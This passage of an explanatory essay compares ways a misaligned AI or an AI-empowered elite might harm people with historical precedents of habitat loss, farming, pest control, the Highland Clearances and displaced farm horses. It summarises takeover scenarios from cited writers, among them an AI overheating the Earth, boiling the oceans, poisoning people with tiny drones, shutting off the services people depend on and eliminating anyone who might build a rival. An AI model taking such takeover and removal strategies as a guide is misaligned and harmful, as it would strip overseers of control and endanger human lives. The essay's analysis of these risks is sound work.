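| 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches boiling point | 10,800 times | 470 | 65 | 13 |

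Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era. The 15% figure comes from Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which reports that AI's electricity use has grown at about that rate over the last five years. They calculate that 67 years of such growth would boil the Earth's surface. However, they apply the rate to all the world's energy use from the start, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's actual share would delay the boiling by several decades. But the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before it boiled, as *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out.

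*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the fastest case, estimating from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If its energy use doubled as quickly, much of the Earth would be unlivable about ten years after the economy reached today's global energy use. Machines that gave off a tenth of the heat for the same output would delay this by only three or four doublings.

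People would start dying well before average warming reached 12 °C. Sherwood and Huber proposed that humans cannot survive six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, meaning air so hot and humid that evaporation cannot cool anything below 35 °C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports their estimate that such heat would occur somewhere every year after 5 to 7 °C of global warming. Later models suggest that 3 to 4 °C would be enough in the Persian Gulf and South Asia. The highest survivable wet-bulb temperature is probably below 35 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates it at about 22 to 34 °C for older adults, depending on conditions such as humidity and sunshine. Air conditioning would keep some people alive if the AI left them electricity.

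An AI that ran on sunlight would heat the planet less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Solar panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. But they need land, and if they turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, as good ones do now, they would cover all the land on Earth after about eight doublings of today's energy use. People would lose their farms before they died of the heat, which would be literal habitat destruction.

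The wildlife precedent may be too optimistic in one respect, because human builders have a reason to stop that an AI would lack. People who clear forests still need air, water and temperatures that also suit blackbirds, so their own needs give wildlife a little protection. Factories can tolerate much harsher conditions. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, fusion plants in Yudkowsky and Soares's book multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans but not for the factories.

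The AI could also move its industry off Earth. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that it would want to, because AI works best in a cold vacuum, away from water, and has no reason to compete with humans for their planet. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies already plan to put data centres in orbit. This is a serious objection to the heat estimate, which assumes that all the growth happens on Earth. Still, the first rockets and mining machines would have to come from factories on Earth, and if those factories doubled every year, leaving a few years late could be enough to ruin the climate. An indifferent AI would also have no reason to leave sooner to spare people from the heat.

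### Side effects, exploitation and pest control

In these writers' scenarios, ruining living conditions is only one of the ways an AI kills people. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, lists the technologies in their book's final scenario, including a plan to boil the oceans as coolant and drones smaller than insects that could deliver botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest known poisons. Stock doesn't expect a catastrophe, but he describes how an AI could cause one. It would wait a century while people came to depend on it for everything, then switch itself off. He thinks 95% of people would die within months, after which the AI would restart and hunt down the rest.

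| Route | Proposed by | Kind of harm | Animal precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry overheats the Earth | Christiano, replying to Soares | Side-effect harm | Seals losing their sea ice |
| Panels and reactors cover the land | Bostrom | Side-effect harm | Blackbirds losing a wood |
| A Dyson sphere cuts off sunlight | Soares | Side-effect harm | Ants in a flooded valley |
| The AI boils the oceans as coolant | Yudkowsky and Soares | Side-effect harm | Fish in a river that farmers drain for irrigation |
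| The AI uses human bodies as material | Yudkowsky | Exploitation | Anchoveta ground into fishmeal |
| The AI takes brains apart for information | Bostrom | Exploitation | Laboratory animals |
| The AI kills possible makers of rival AIs | Soares | Removal | Wolves near sheep |
| Tiny drones poison people | Yudkowsky and Soares | Removal | Insects in a sprayed field |
| The AI switches off everything people rely on | Stock | Removal | Mosquitoes in a drained marsh |

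If an AI burned the biosphere, as Soares imagines, it would be exploiting the trees and animals it burned. People would also starve because the crops were gone, but their starvation would be a side effect, like the harm to a woodpecker when its forest is logged.

Only the first four rows fit the habitat precedent. Pest control is a better guide to the last three, and it leads to different predictions. A builder harms whatever lives on the site and stops when the building is finished, whereas a pest controller looks for particular animals, wherever they are, and ignores the harmless ones nearby. Beauty gives a pest little protection, as the history of wolves shows. A pest is safest if it can do no damage, or if killing it would cost more than the damage. If an AI treated humans as pests, the people in most danger would be those who could build a rival to it, cut its power or launch nuclear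 weapons. People in a fishing village with no computers might be fairly safe until the sea got too warm.

Removing a threat also doesn't always require killing. Shepherds use fences and guard dogs as well as guns. One commenter on Soares's post argued that an advanced AI could run several superintelligent police for every human, since they would use few resources compared with feeding the human. If so, Soares is wrong that killing would be easier, at least for an AI that already controls the world's industry. But Christiano thinks a weak AI may kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because it has no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. He thinks a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using negligible resources.

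This suggests that the kind of harm would change as the AI grew stronger. The main danger would be that it deliberately removed humans while they could still defeat it, and that it harmed them as a side effect of its other activities once they couldn't. In Bostrom's scenario, too, the AI can skip the strike only if it is sure that humans cannot interfere.

Christiano thinks AI is less likely to kill people purely out of indifference, while gathering resources, than for any of three other reasons. The first is the violence of a takeover by weak AIs. The second is war between powerful AIs, in which each has to build quickly or seize resources from humans to avoid losing to the others. The third is that AIs might have particular preferences that are bad for people, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, being too impatient to delay expanding into space, or disliking humans.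 His ranking counts against Soares's explanation, but much less against the habitat precedent. If AIs ruin the climate because they are racing each other, or pave over the Earth because they want a data centre there, the human deaths are still side effects, as animal deaths often were when people destroyed habitat in a hurry or because they wanted a particular valley.

### Whether humans would stay useful

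The habitat precedent also assumes that the AI has no use for living humans. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in *Resources for Chapter 5*, arguing that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. That seems right when technology is close to its physical limits, but before then an AI might want several things from people.

The most obvious use for humans is labour. An AI that took over tomorrow would need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Stock thinks that humans would make ideal servants because they are cheap and already work day and night to give AI more computing power. He suggests that an AI could let them believe that it was serving them. But a servant has to cost less than a robot that does the same work, and in his own extermination scenario the AI spends the century training robots to do everything that people do. Dependence on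 human workers would probably delay the danger until the AI had automated mines, factories and repairs. Until then, people could still strike or switch the AI off, which would protect them but would also give the AI a reason to get rid of them later.

Human brains would be useful as a source of information for an even shorter time. Bostrom imagines the AI taking brains apart, scanning them and moving the data to a safer and more efficient format. This would kill the person, and the AI would have no use for them once it had the data.

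Trade between an AI and humans might last longer. Humans don't trade with ants, and people often give this as a reason to doubt that an AI would trade with humans. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and mending cracks in places nobody can reach. She estimates that a million ants could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't tell them what work they want done or what they would offer in return. An AI could talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

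Grace accepts that an AI may eventually do everything better than people, and expects human work to survive only in niches, perhaps for a while. Economists' standard reply to the first point is the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one saves time by leaving some tasks to the other. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him.

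But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land would supply around 20 kilowatts on average, more than a hundred times the energy in one person's food. To be worth feeding, a person would have to do more for the AI than its machines could do with those 20 kilowatts. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The principle also assumes that the stronger party can't seize the weaker one's land. Soares goes further and argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart and rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

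Talking to an animal hasn't always led to trade either. A shepherd can give a sheepdog quite precise instructions, and the dog gets food and shelter, but this is closer to farming than to trade. A more hopeful version of the farming precedent starts from such cases. People house and feed honeybees because bees pollinate crops, and pet cats live more comfortably than wild ones. An AI might similarly look after humans, either for something they already provide or because they could turn out to be useful later.

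An AI could still have a use for humans after it stopped needing their labour, because some uses depend on people being human. An AI that wanted to understand how evolved minds behave, perhaps because it expected to meet aliens, could learn things from humans that it couldn't learn from robots. Some commenters on Soares's post also suggest that aliens might pay it to keep humans alive. But for most of these purposes the AI would need only a small population, and for some, stored brain scans could be enough. A laboratory that needs a few hundred mice has no reason to protect the mice in the surrounding fields. People the AI didn't need could still be harmed as a side effect of its other activities.

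Grace points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move, which saves others the trouble of killing it. Nearly everyone could make an AI this offer, and it would be valuable for as long as people were in the AI's way. The contractor can't warn the blackbird that he will start felling on Monday, but an AI could tell a town to leave by Monday, and most people would go. Moving would save their lives only if they had somewhere to live afterwards, which animals that escape from a cleared forest often don't. If the AI's industry was overheating the whole planet, people would also need the AI to build them cooled shelters.

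## Would a small group of people with powerful AI treat everyone else this way?

A powerful AI might stay under the control of a small group of people. If machines could give the group everything it wanted, it would have as little practical use for other people as the contractor has for the blackbird. But its members would still have relatives, habits and laws, which an indifferent superintelligence would lack.

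### How rulers could stop needing people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how this could happen in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. In their view, governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because good programmers were hard to find.

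This dependence gives people leverage. Workers can strike, officials can stall, and soldiers can desert. In Petrograd in 1917, troops with orders to fire on demonstrators joined the revolt instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over the work of the economy, the civil service and the army. A ruler who lived off taxes on a few AI companies would lose little if everyone else stopped working, and an army of drones would have no soldiers to change sides.

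Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals. People in these countries often end up poorer than people in countries with more varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger version of this effect, because oil eventually runs out and still needs people to work the wells. They suggest watching where a government's money comes from. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. The closer the share of revenue from taxes on AI companies gets to the Saudi figure, the less a government needs its people to earn wages.

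Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

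Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to threats can change his mind later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right, Oman is weak evidence that people would do well under an elite that had nothing to fear from them.

Companies' need for customers wouldn't necessarily stop an elite from letting everyone else become poor, because rich people and governments can buy from each other. Drago and Laine mention colonising Mars, excavating the oceans and defending one's position against rivals, any of which could keep many factories busy without any sales to the public.

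Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone sets out to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and can pay for it with wages from their own job. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, a share that has changed little in over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people lose business to firms that don't, even if every manager would prefer to keep the staff.

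On this account, the elite may not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do so much work so quickly that nobody can supervise it properly. Owners who let AI choose their investments, suppliers and staff could remain rich on paper for years after they had stopped making any decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI combined with a gradual loss of human power. The progress could well be interrupted, because people would keep much of their leverage until quite late. But they would have to use it while most of them still had good jobs, and people seldom strike over a threat they expect to arrive in ten years.

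### Needing people or only wanting their land

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright made the difference between useful and useless victims central to his theory of class in his book *Class Counts* (1997). *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents* gives his three conditions for exploitation. First, the exploiter is better off because the exploited are worse off. Second, this happens because the exploited have no access to some productive resource, such as land or factories. Third, the exploiter takes the fruits of their labour. If only the first two hold, Wright calls the relationship "nonexploitative economic oppression".

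An exploiter would lose money if the people he exploits vanished, whereas an oppressor who wanted only their land would welcome it. Wright is writing about human labour, but a farmer would also lose money if his hens vanished.

Erik Olin Wright's *Class Counts* illustrates exploitation with the shmoo, an animal from the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that provides food and other necessities for free. If everyone had a shmoo, nobody would have to take a miserable job to eat, so employers would rather destroy all the shmoos than let everyone have one. Wright thinks colonial governments faced much the same problem with peasants who could live off their own land. In nineteenth-century South Africa, officials imposed a hut tax payable in cash so that peasants would have to earn the money in the mines.

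An elite with robot miners would have no reason to impose a hut tax, because it wouldn't need to push people into wage labor. It could leave peasants and their means of subsistence alone, unless it wanted their land.

Wright's main historical examples are South Africa and North America. European settlers drove people off the land in both places, but in South Africa they then depended on those people as farm workers and later as miners, and killing the miners would have closed the mines. In North America the settlers mostly didn't need Native American labour, and Wright argues that this made genocide possible as a response to resistance. Another sociologist, Aage Sørensen, objected that both groups of settlers gained at other people's expense and that it was unclear what the point about labour added. Wright replied that it helps to predict what the powerful will do when their victims fight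 back.

Wright (2004), in *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, also predicts that exploiters and people who only want land will use propaganda differently. Exploiters need cooperation, so they try to persuade the exploited that the arrangement is fair, which usually means conceding something to them. People who only want land have no need to persuade those they are driving off it, so any justification they give is meant to ease their own side's conscience. On this view, it would be a worse sign if an AI-empowered elite stopped trying to win over the public than if it lied to the public constantly.

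Unlike the contractor, Wright's oppressor would find the job easier if nobody were there. People defend their homes, hold titles to them and complain to newspapers, so anyone who wants the land has to deal with them first, which makes the harm a case of removal rather than a side effect. An elite would cause side-effect harm in the strict sense mainly by taking something people needed without having to confront them, for instance by buying up the electricity supply.

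### Settlers and sheep

Wolfe (2006) argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* that settler colonialism follows a "logic of elimination". Settlers come to stay, and building a new society on the land they have seized requires removing the older one. Wolfe distinguishes elimination from genocide, although elimination has often led to genocide. A government can also dissolve a people by breaking up its land, sending its children to boarding schools or absorbing its members as ordinary citizens.

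The difference between wanting labour and wanting land affected how Americans defined race. Wolfe observes that the children of enslaved women counted as slaves whoever their fathers were, which gave slaveholders more workers. But white ancestry made a person count as less Native American, so over time fewer people had a claim to land.

Real settlers harmed Native Americans in several ways. They also traded with them for furs, and Spanish missions in California depended on Native American workers. Smallpox and measles probably killed far more Native Americans than settlers' guns did, and mostly spread without anyone planning it. On the Great Plains, hunters nearly wiped out the bison to sell the hides, and the hunger this caused was a side effect. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it would starve Plains peoples into submission, so for them destroying the habitat was a way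 to remove the people who depended on it.

The Highland Clearances are a closer precedent for an elite that stops needing its own people. Before the mid-eighteenth century, a chief in the Scottish Highlands wanted many tenants because they were his soldiers. The British government then crushed the Jacobite rising of 1745–46 and broke the chiefs' military power. After that, tenants were valuable mainly for their rent, and sheep farmers from the south could pay far more. Over the following century, landlords evicted tens of thousands of people. On the Sutherland estate, agents burned roof timbers so that families couldn't move back in.

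Many landlords still had a use for the people they evicted. They resettled families on coastal plots too small to feed them, so that the tenants would have to fish or gather kelp, a seaweed burned to make ash for soap and glass. While kelp sold well, Highland landlords feared losing their workers and supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. Kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, and within a few decades some of the same estates were paying for their tenants' passage to Canada.

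Within a generation, landlords went from exploiting the kelp gatherers to removing them, though the gatherers worked as hard as ever. In the 1840s, blight ruined the potatoes that families on the small plots depended on. Much of the hunger was a side effect of the earlier resettlement that no landlord had wanted, because they had put people where one bad harvest could cause a famine.

The evictions became much harder after 1886, when Parliament gave these small tenants, known as crofters, security of tenure. They had withheld rent and occupied land, and many had gained the vote in 1884. By then crofters had little economic value to their landlords, which suggests that political rights can protect people who are no longer useful. But the landlords didn't control Parliament on their own, and the country still depended on human labour.

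### Losing a bidding war

People can be displaced without anyone evicting them if they can no longer afford to stay. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have worked out how this could happen when machines can do any work that people do. Each additional machine pushes wages down, because an employer won't pay a person more than a machine costs. Wages can recover if people build more of everything else that workers use, such as tools and factories, but not if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. In that case real wages fall and landowners get the gains.

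A small example shows the mechanism. An island has 100 workers and 100 fields, and a single landlord owns all the fields. Its output, in sacks of grain, is

Y = 20 × √(T × (H + M))

where T is the number of fields, H the number of human workers and M the number of machines, each of which does one person's work. Workers and machines earn what one more of them would add to the harvest, and a field earns what one more field would add. Another 20 fields, which also belong to the landlord, hold the workers' houses and the solar panels that supply their energy. Each worker rents a tenth of a field for a house and another tenth for panels, and eats four sacks of grain a year.

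| Sacks a year | No machines | 300 machines | 2,400 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island's harvest | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Wage | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Rent of one field | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Worker's housing | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Worker's energy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Worker's total living costs | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Left over, if the worker owns no land | 4 | −3 | −12 |
| Left over, if the worker owns 1.2 fields | 16 | 21 | 48 |

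With 300 machines the harvest doubles, but a worker without land can no longer afford to live on the island. The harm is a side effect for the machines' owner, who wanted grain and may never have met the workers. The landlord who evicts tenants for unpaid rent and puts machines on their plots removes them deliberately, though without ill will and quite possibly with regret. The example leaves out the machines' energy use, which would push rents up further.

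The last row shows the same island with the land divided equally. Every worker gains from the machines, because their income from rent rises by more than their wages fall. A transfer could achieve something similar without dividing the land. With 300 machines, each worker loses seven sacks, five in wages and two in higher living costs, so the workers lose 700 in total. The landlord gains 1,200. A 35% tax on the rent from the 100 farmed fields would repay the workers in full and still leave the landlord 500 sacks better off than before the machines came. With 2,400 machines, a 32% tax would be enough.

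Korinek and Stiglitz draw the same conclusion more generally. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so in principle a government can compensate everyone who loses without slowing the economy. The island always has enough grain, but its workers depend on whether somebody with the power to tax the landlord wants to do so.

Ownership is also easy to lose. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell their land, since AI systems or their owners could make more money from it and would offer a high price. They suggest it may be necessary to restrict such sales and give people permanent rights to a supply of energy, which would create a sort of human reservation. Native Americans lost much of their land after the US government began splitting many reservations into individual plots in 1887. The government opened the leftover land to settlers, and many owners sold their plots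 or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934, the land in Native American hands had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

The island could lose its people through low birth rates as well as starvation. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people choose how many children to have. If homes became too expensive for families, the population could shrink over several generations with hardly anyone dying early.

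### Data centres and dearer phones

AI companies already outbid other people for some resources, though the effects are mild. Their data centres need electricity, water for cooling and large numbers of memory chips. Chip makers have shifted production towards the kinds of memory these data centres use, which leaves less memory for phones and laptops and makes them more expensive.

If someone can't afford a phone because AI companies are buying so many memory chips, that harm is a side effect. The AI companies want the chips and gain nothing from higher phone prices, though chip makers profit from the shortage. The chip shortage should also be easier to fix than the shortage of fields on the island, because manufacturers can build more factories.

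People who live near data centres have started to resist them. They complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and some American councils have rejected projects after residents objected.

Unlike blackbirds, people can vote out a council that approves a car park. At present, residents can stop a building even if its owner doesn't need their labour, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant them harm. But voting protects only people who can vote where the decision is made. A company that loses in one town can build in another, and a family in Kenya that can no longer afford a phone has no say over a data centre in Ohio.

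### Why an elite might be kinder than the argument implies

Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations don't look after people out of kindness. This may be roughly true of companies, but an elite would consist of individuals, and most people would find it hard to watch a neighbour starve. But personal ties alone wouldn't protect many people. If each member of an elite of 10,000 looked after 200 relatives and friends, that would cover at most two million people, or one person in 4,000. Everyone else would depend on the elite's sympathy for strangers. People can also put money before kinship. Highland chiefs and their tenants often shared a surname and thought of themselves as one family, but many chiefs still evicted their tenants.

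An elite would also have rivals, both abroad and among its own members. A faction might offer people something in return for their support, as politicians do now, but this would help people only while public support still affected who won. Rivalry could also discourage generosity. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI.

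Laws on property and welfare might outlast the conditions that produced them. Rich people rely on property law to settle disputes among themselves, so they may hesitate to weaken it by seizing ordinary people's homes. Many ordinary people also own houses or have pensions invested in companies, which would put them in the position of the islanders with land. Pensions and unemployment benefits already support people who don't work, and voters defend them fiercely. These protections seem the strongest reason to doubt that an elite would treat people like wildlife, because wild animals have never owned their habitat. But property law protects owners, and most of the Highland evictions were legal because the tenants had no title to the land their families had farmed for generations.

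Norway is the most encouraging example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the public has shared in the benefits. Drago and Laine accept this but emphasise that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. They cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. If AI works like oil, countries would need good institutions before the money arrives.

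Oil also supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still has good reason to want Norwegians healthy, educated and at work. Norway's example shows that voters can keep control of a large windfall, but not what a government would do if nearly all its money came from machines. And the fund belongs to Norwegians. If most AI companies pay their taxes in two or three countries, those countries could be as generous to their own citizens as Norway is and still leave most of the world's people to compete with machines for land and energy.

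## Is it worse to be used or to be in the way?

Life was hard for the Highland kelp gatherers both while their landlords needed them and after the kelp stopped selling, and it isn't obvious which period was worse. Some who later reached Canada came to own land. Animals provide many more cases to compare, because people have used some species and displaced others for thousands of years.

### More animals, worse lives

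People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to UN data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total was 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. About 31 billion farmed animals, not counting fish, are alive at any one time, according to *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019). The two figures imply that a farmed land animal lives for roughly four months on average.

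Wild mammals now make up only 5% of the weight of all mammals, while livestock and pets make up 59% and humans 36%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild land mammals make up only 2%, about as much as the world's dogs. The figures for birds are less certain. Poultry probably outweigh wild birds by more than two to one, but their share of total bird weight could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

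Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domestic mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where they did the work, now puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes and humans and domestic mammals at 1.1 billion. Livestock partly replaced wild animals, but fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops also produced far more food than the land had supplied before, and the animals people wanted got a share of it.

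But using animals doesn't always increase their numbers. The total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, largely because whalers killed whales for oil and meat. Whalers had little reason to spare a whale that the next ship could take, whereas a farmer who spares a heifer owns her calves. Use increases animals' numbers when the user controls their breeding and can keep others from taking them.

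That control also makes their lives worse. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live in factory farms, though they warn that this relies on data of unclear origin. *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024) puts the figure for farmed animals in the United States at 99%. Breeders have raised the growth rate of meat chickens by over 400% since the 1950s, and the birds now reach full size in five or six weeks. Their muscles grow faster than their bones, so many have trouble standing (Our World in Data, *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*).

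If a contractor fells one wood, the blackbirds in the next wood may be hungrier and more crowded than before, and their lives may not have been very good to begin with. But they still choose their own mates and nest sites, and nobody has redesigned their species or runs their lives for profit.

### Reaching the user

An egg farmer loses money when hens die, so he feeds them, vaccinates them and keeps foxes out. But he has no reason to do more for them than is profitable. A meat chicken that limps through its last week still sells, which is why producers put up with so much lameness.

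Campaigners can try to change what pays for farmers by appealing to the companies that buy from them. In the Better Chicken Commitment (in Europe, the European Chicken Commitment), food companies promise to meet standards that include using slower-growing breeds. Welfare Footprint's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that this spares each bird at least 33 hours of disabling pain, with a range of 13 to 53 hours. Many catering companies have struggled to keep the promise and blame the cost, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence*. Still, campaigners know which companies to approach and what to ask for.

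It is harder to defend a blackbird whose wood is cleared for a car park than an animal that is farmed. Drivers don't know which car parks used to be woods, and they would probably still need to park if they did. Shoppers can refuse beef from recently cleared land, but only if someone traces each animal back to its pasture.

Humans might not have this defence even if an AI did use them. The chicken campaign works because the people who buy chicken can sympathise with chickens. An AI that used people for its own purposes might have no customers to lobby. People could refuse to cooperate, which hens can't do, but slaveholders often overcame refusal with punishment.

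### Wool, skins and trophies

Some conservationists have tried to protect wild animals by giving people a use for them. Their best-known success is the vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama that lives high in the Andes and grows some of the finest wool in the world. Hunters killed vicuñas for their fleece, and by 1960 only about 14,500 remained (Vilá and Arzamendia, 2022, *Weaving a vicuña shawl*). Today, Andean communities round up wild vicuñas, shear them and let them go. There are now about 500,000 (IUCN South American Camelid Specialist Group, *Poaching of Vicuña and the Illegal Commercialization of its Fiber*).

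Supporters say that "a sheared vicuña is a saved vicuña", a slogan repeated in a fact sheet on Peru from CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade. The wool is valuable, with bidding starting at $450 a kilo when three Peruvian associations sold theirs in October 2026, according to Gestión's *Serfor* (2026). In Bolivia, at least, using vicuñas gave people a reason to keep them. Herders there used to see the animals mainly as competition for pasture, but the country's fact sheet from CITES (2019) reports that vicuñas have become an economic asset, which has reduced poaching and led communities to guard them. Bolivia's vicuña population grew from about 3,000 in 1969 to 163,331 in 2018.

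However, the recovery began before the shearing. Governments first banned hunting and the wool trade and set up reserves. Around Pampa Galeras, Peru's main reserve, the count rose from 1,072 vicuñas in 1965 to 17,916 in 1975, two years before managers began killing some for wool, hides and meat. Dourojeanni (2026), who gives these figures in *Para salvar la vicuña*, nevertheless favours culling and blames slower growth after 1980 partly on the government's decision to stop it. His evidence is weak, because he compares growth around one reserve with later growth across the country, and Shining Path guerrillas burned down the reserve's headquarters in the meantime. Income from wool seems to explain why herders still tolerate half a million vicuñas better than it explains how the species escaped extinction.

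Critics also object to how the money is divided. Andean communities receive 2–6% of the retail price of a vicuña garment. The Business of Fashion reported that the fashion house Loro Piana sells a sweater for about $9,000 and pays the community of Lucanas about $280 for the wool in it, and that villagers shear the animals unpaid. Loro Piana replied that the community earns up to several hundred thousand dollars a year for a single day's harvest, according to Robb Report.

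Legal sales also let poachers pass off their wool as legitimate. The biologist Cristian Bonacic says in Scientific American's *Poaching Upsurge Threatens South America's Iconic Vicuña* that some communities stopped shearing after poachers threatened them.

How an animal lives when people use it depends a great deal on whether a worse life for the animal means a worse product. Argentina tried keeping vicuñas in captivity, but the animals hardly bred, and the scheme made little profit and left families in debt. Vicuñas are freer partly because they do so poorly in captivity. Farmers keep hens in cages because hens lay well there.

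Crocodile ranching has produced both results in one species. Hunters had reduced the saltwater crocodiles of Australia's Northern Territory to about 3,000 by 1971, when the government banned hunting. There are now around 100,000. Since the 1980s, ranchers have paid landowners for eggs from wild nests, which gives them a reason to put up with an animal that eats cattle and occasionally people. Floods and predators would have killed most of the young anyway, so collecting the eggs does the wild population little harm. But the crocodiles that hatch on ranches live in pens until ranchers kill them, within a few years, for the skins that fund the egg payments.

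In southern Africa, the money comes largely from tourists and trophy hunters. A 1996 Namibian law let rural communities form conservancies and keep the income from wildlife, and these now cover about a fifth of the country. Robin Naidoo and colleagues calculated that many conservancies couldn't cover their running costs without hunting fees. Zimbabwe's CAMPFIRE programme, which began in 1989, earned most of its money from hunting, chiefly of elephants. District councils kept a large share of it, and many households received only a few dollars a year, which was little compensation for a trampled field. Hunting also tempts people to turn wildlife into livestock. South African breeders keep thousands of lions in captivity, and some sell them to hunters who want a guaranteed kill.

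### Horses after the tractor

American horses and mules show what can happen to animals when people stop needing them. Farms had almost 26 million in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to Csorba (1959) in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that feeding working animals took about 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915. A horse with no work therefore used crops or land that a farmer could sell or put to another use.

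Much of the early decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reports that mares had about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918. By then, 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four.

Slaughter became more important later, as people came to use horses for meat instead of work. Federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952, mostly to feed dogs and cats. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million from 1940 to 1958, roughly as many as were still alive on farms at the end of that period.

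Some farmers kept their horses after they were no longer useful. In 1956, about 15% of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work, and two-thirds of the farms that worked these animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Some owners were presumably fond of them. But keeping them only delayed the decline. Many people had expected mules to last in the South, where farms were small and labour was cheap, yet mule numbers there plummeted after the Second World War, according to a chapter of George Ellenberg's history in Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*.

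Horse numbers were lowest in the 1960s or 1970s and then recovered, mainly because more people rode for pleasure. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated 9.2 million horses in 2005 and about 6.6 million in 2023. These later counts include horses kept away from farms, so they exaggerate the recovery. The lender Farmer Mac attributes the recent decline partly to the rising cost of feed, hoof care and vets. A horse kept for pleasure is safer than one with no use, but it still depends on its owner being able to afford it.

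The horses that pulled city trams often wore out within about five years, and most riding horses probably live better than they did. So the end of heavy work led to better lives for a smaller number of horses, after the slaughter of millions of others.

The transition could be harsher for humans than it was for horses. Farmers controlled horse breeding, so they could reduce the number of horses mostly by breeding fewer. Those who use human labour don't control how many children people have. Unless people chose to have fewer, their numbers could fall rapidly only if many of those already alive died.

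### Death against a bad life

Humans could face lasting mistreatment if farming is the right precedent, and displacement or extinction if habitat destruction is. The second is arguably preferable, because an AI with no use for people would have no reason to cage them, drug them or breed them to be easier to manage. Farming causes so much suffering because people want what it produces and raise billions of new animals every year to get it. Losing the land or climate that people need to live would be a catastrophe, but it would not involve creating new victims for profit.

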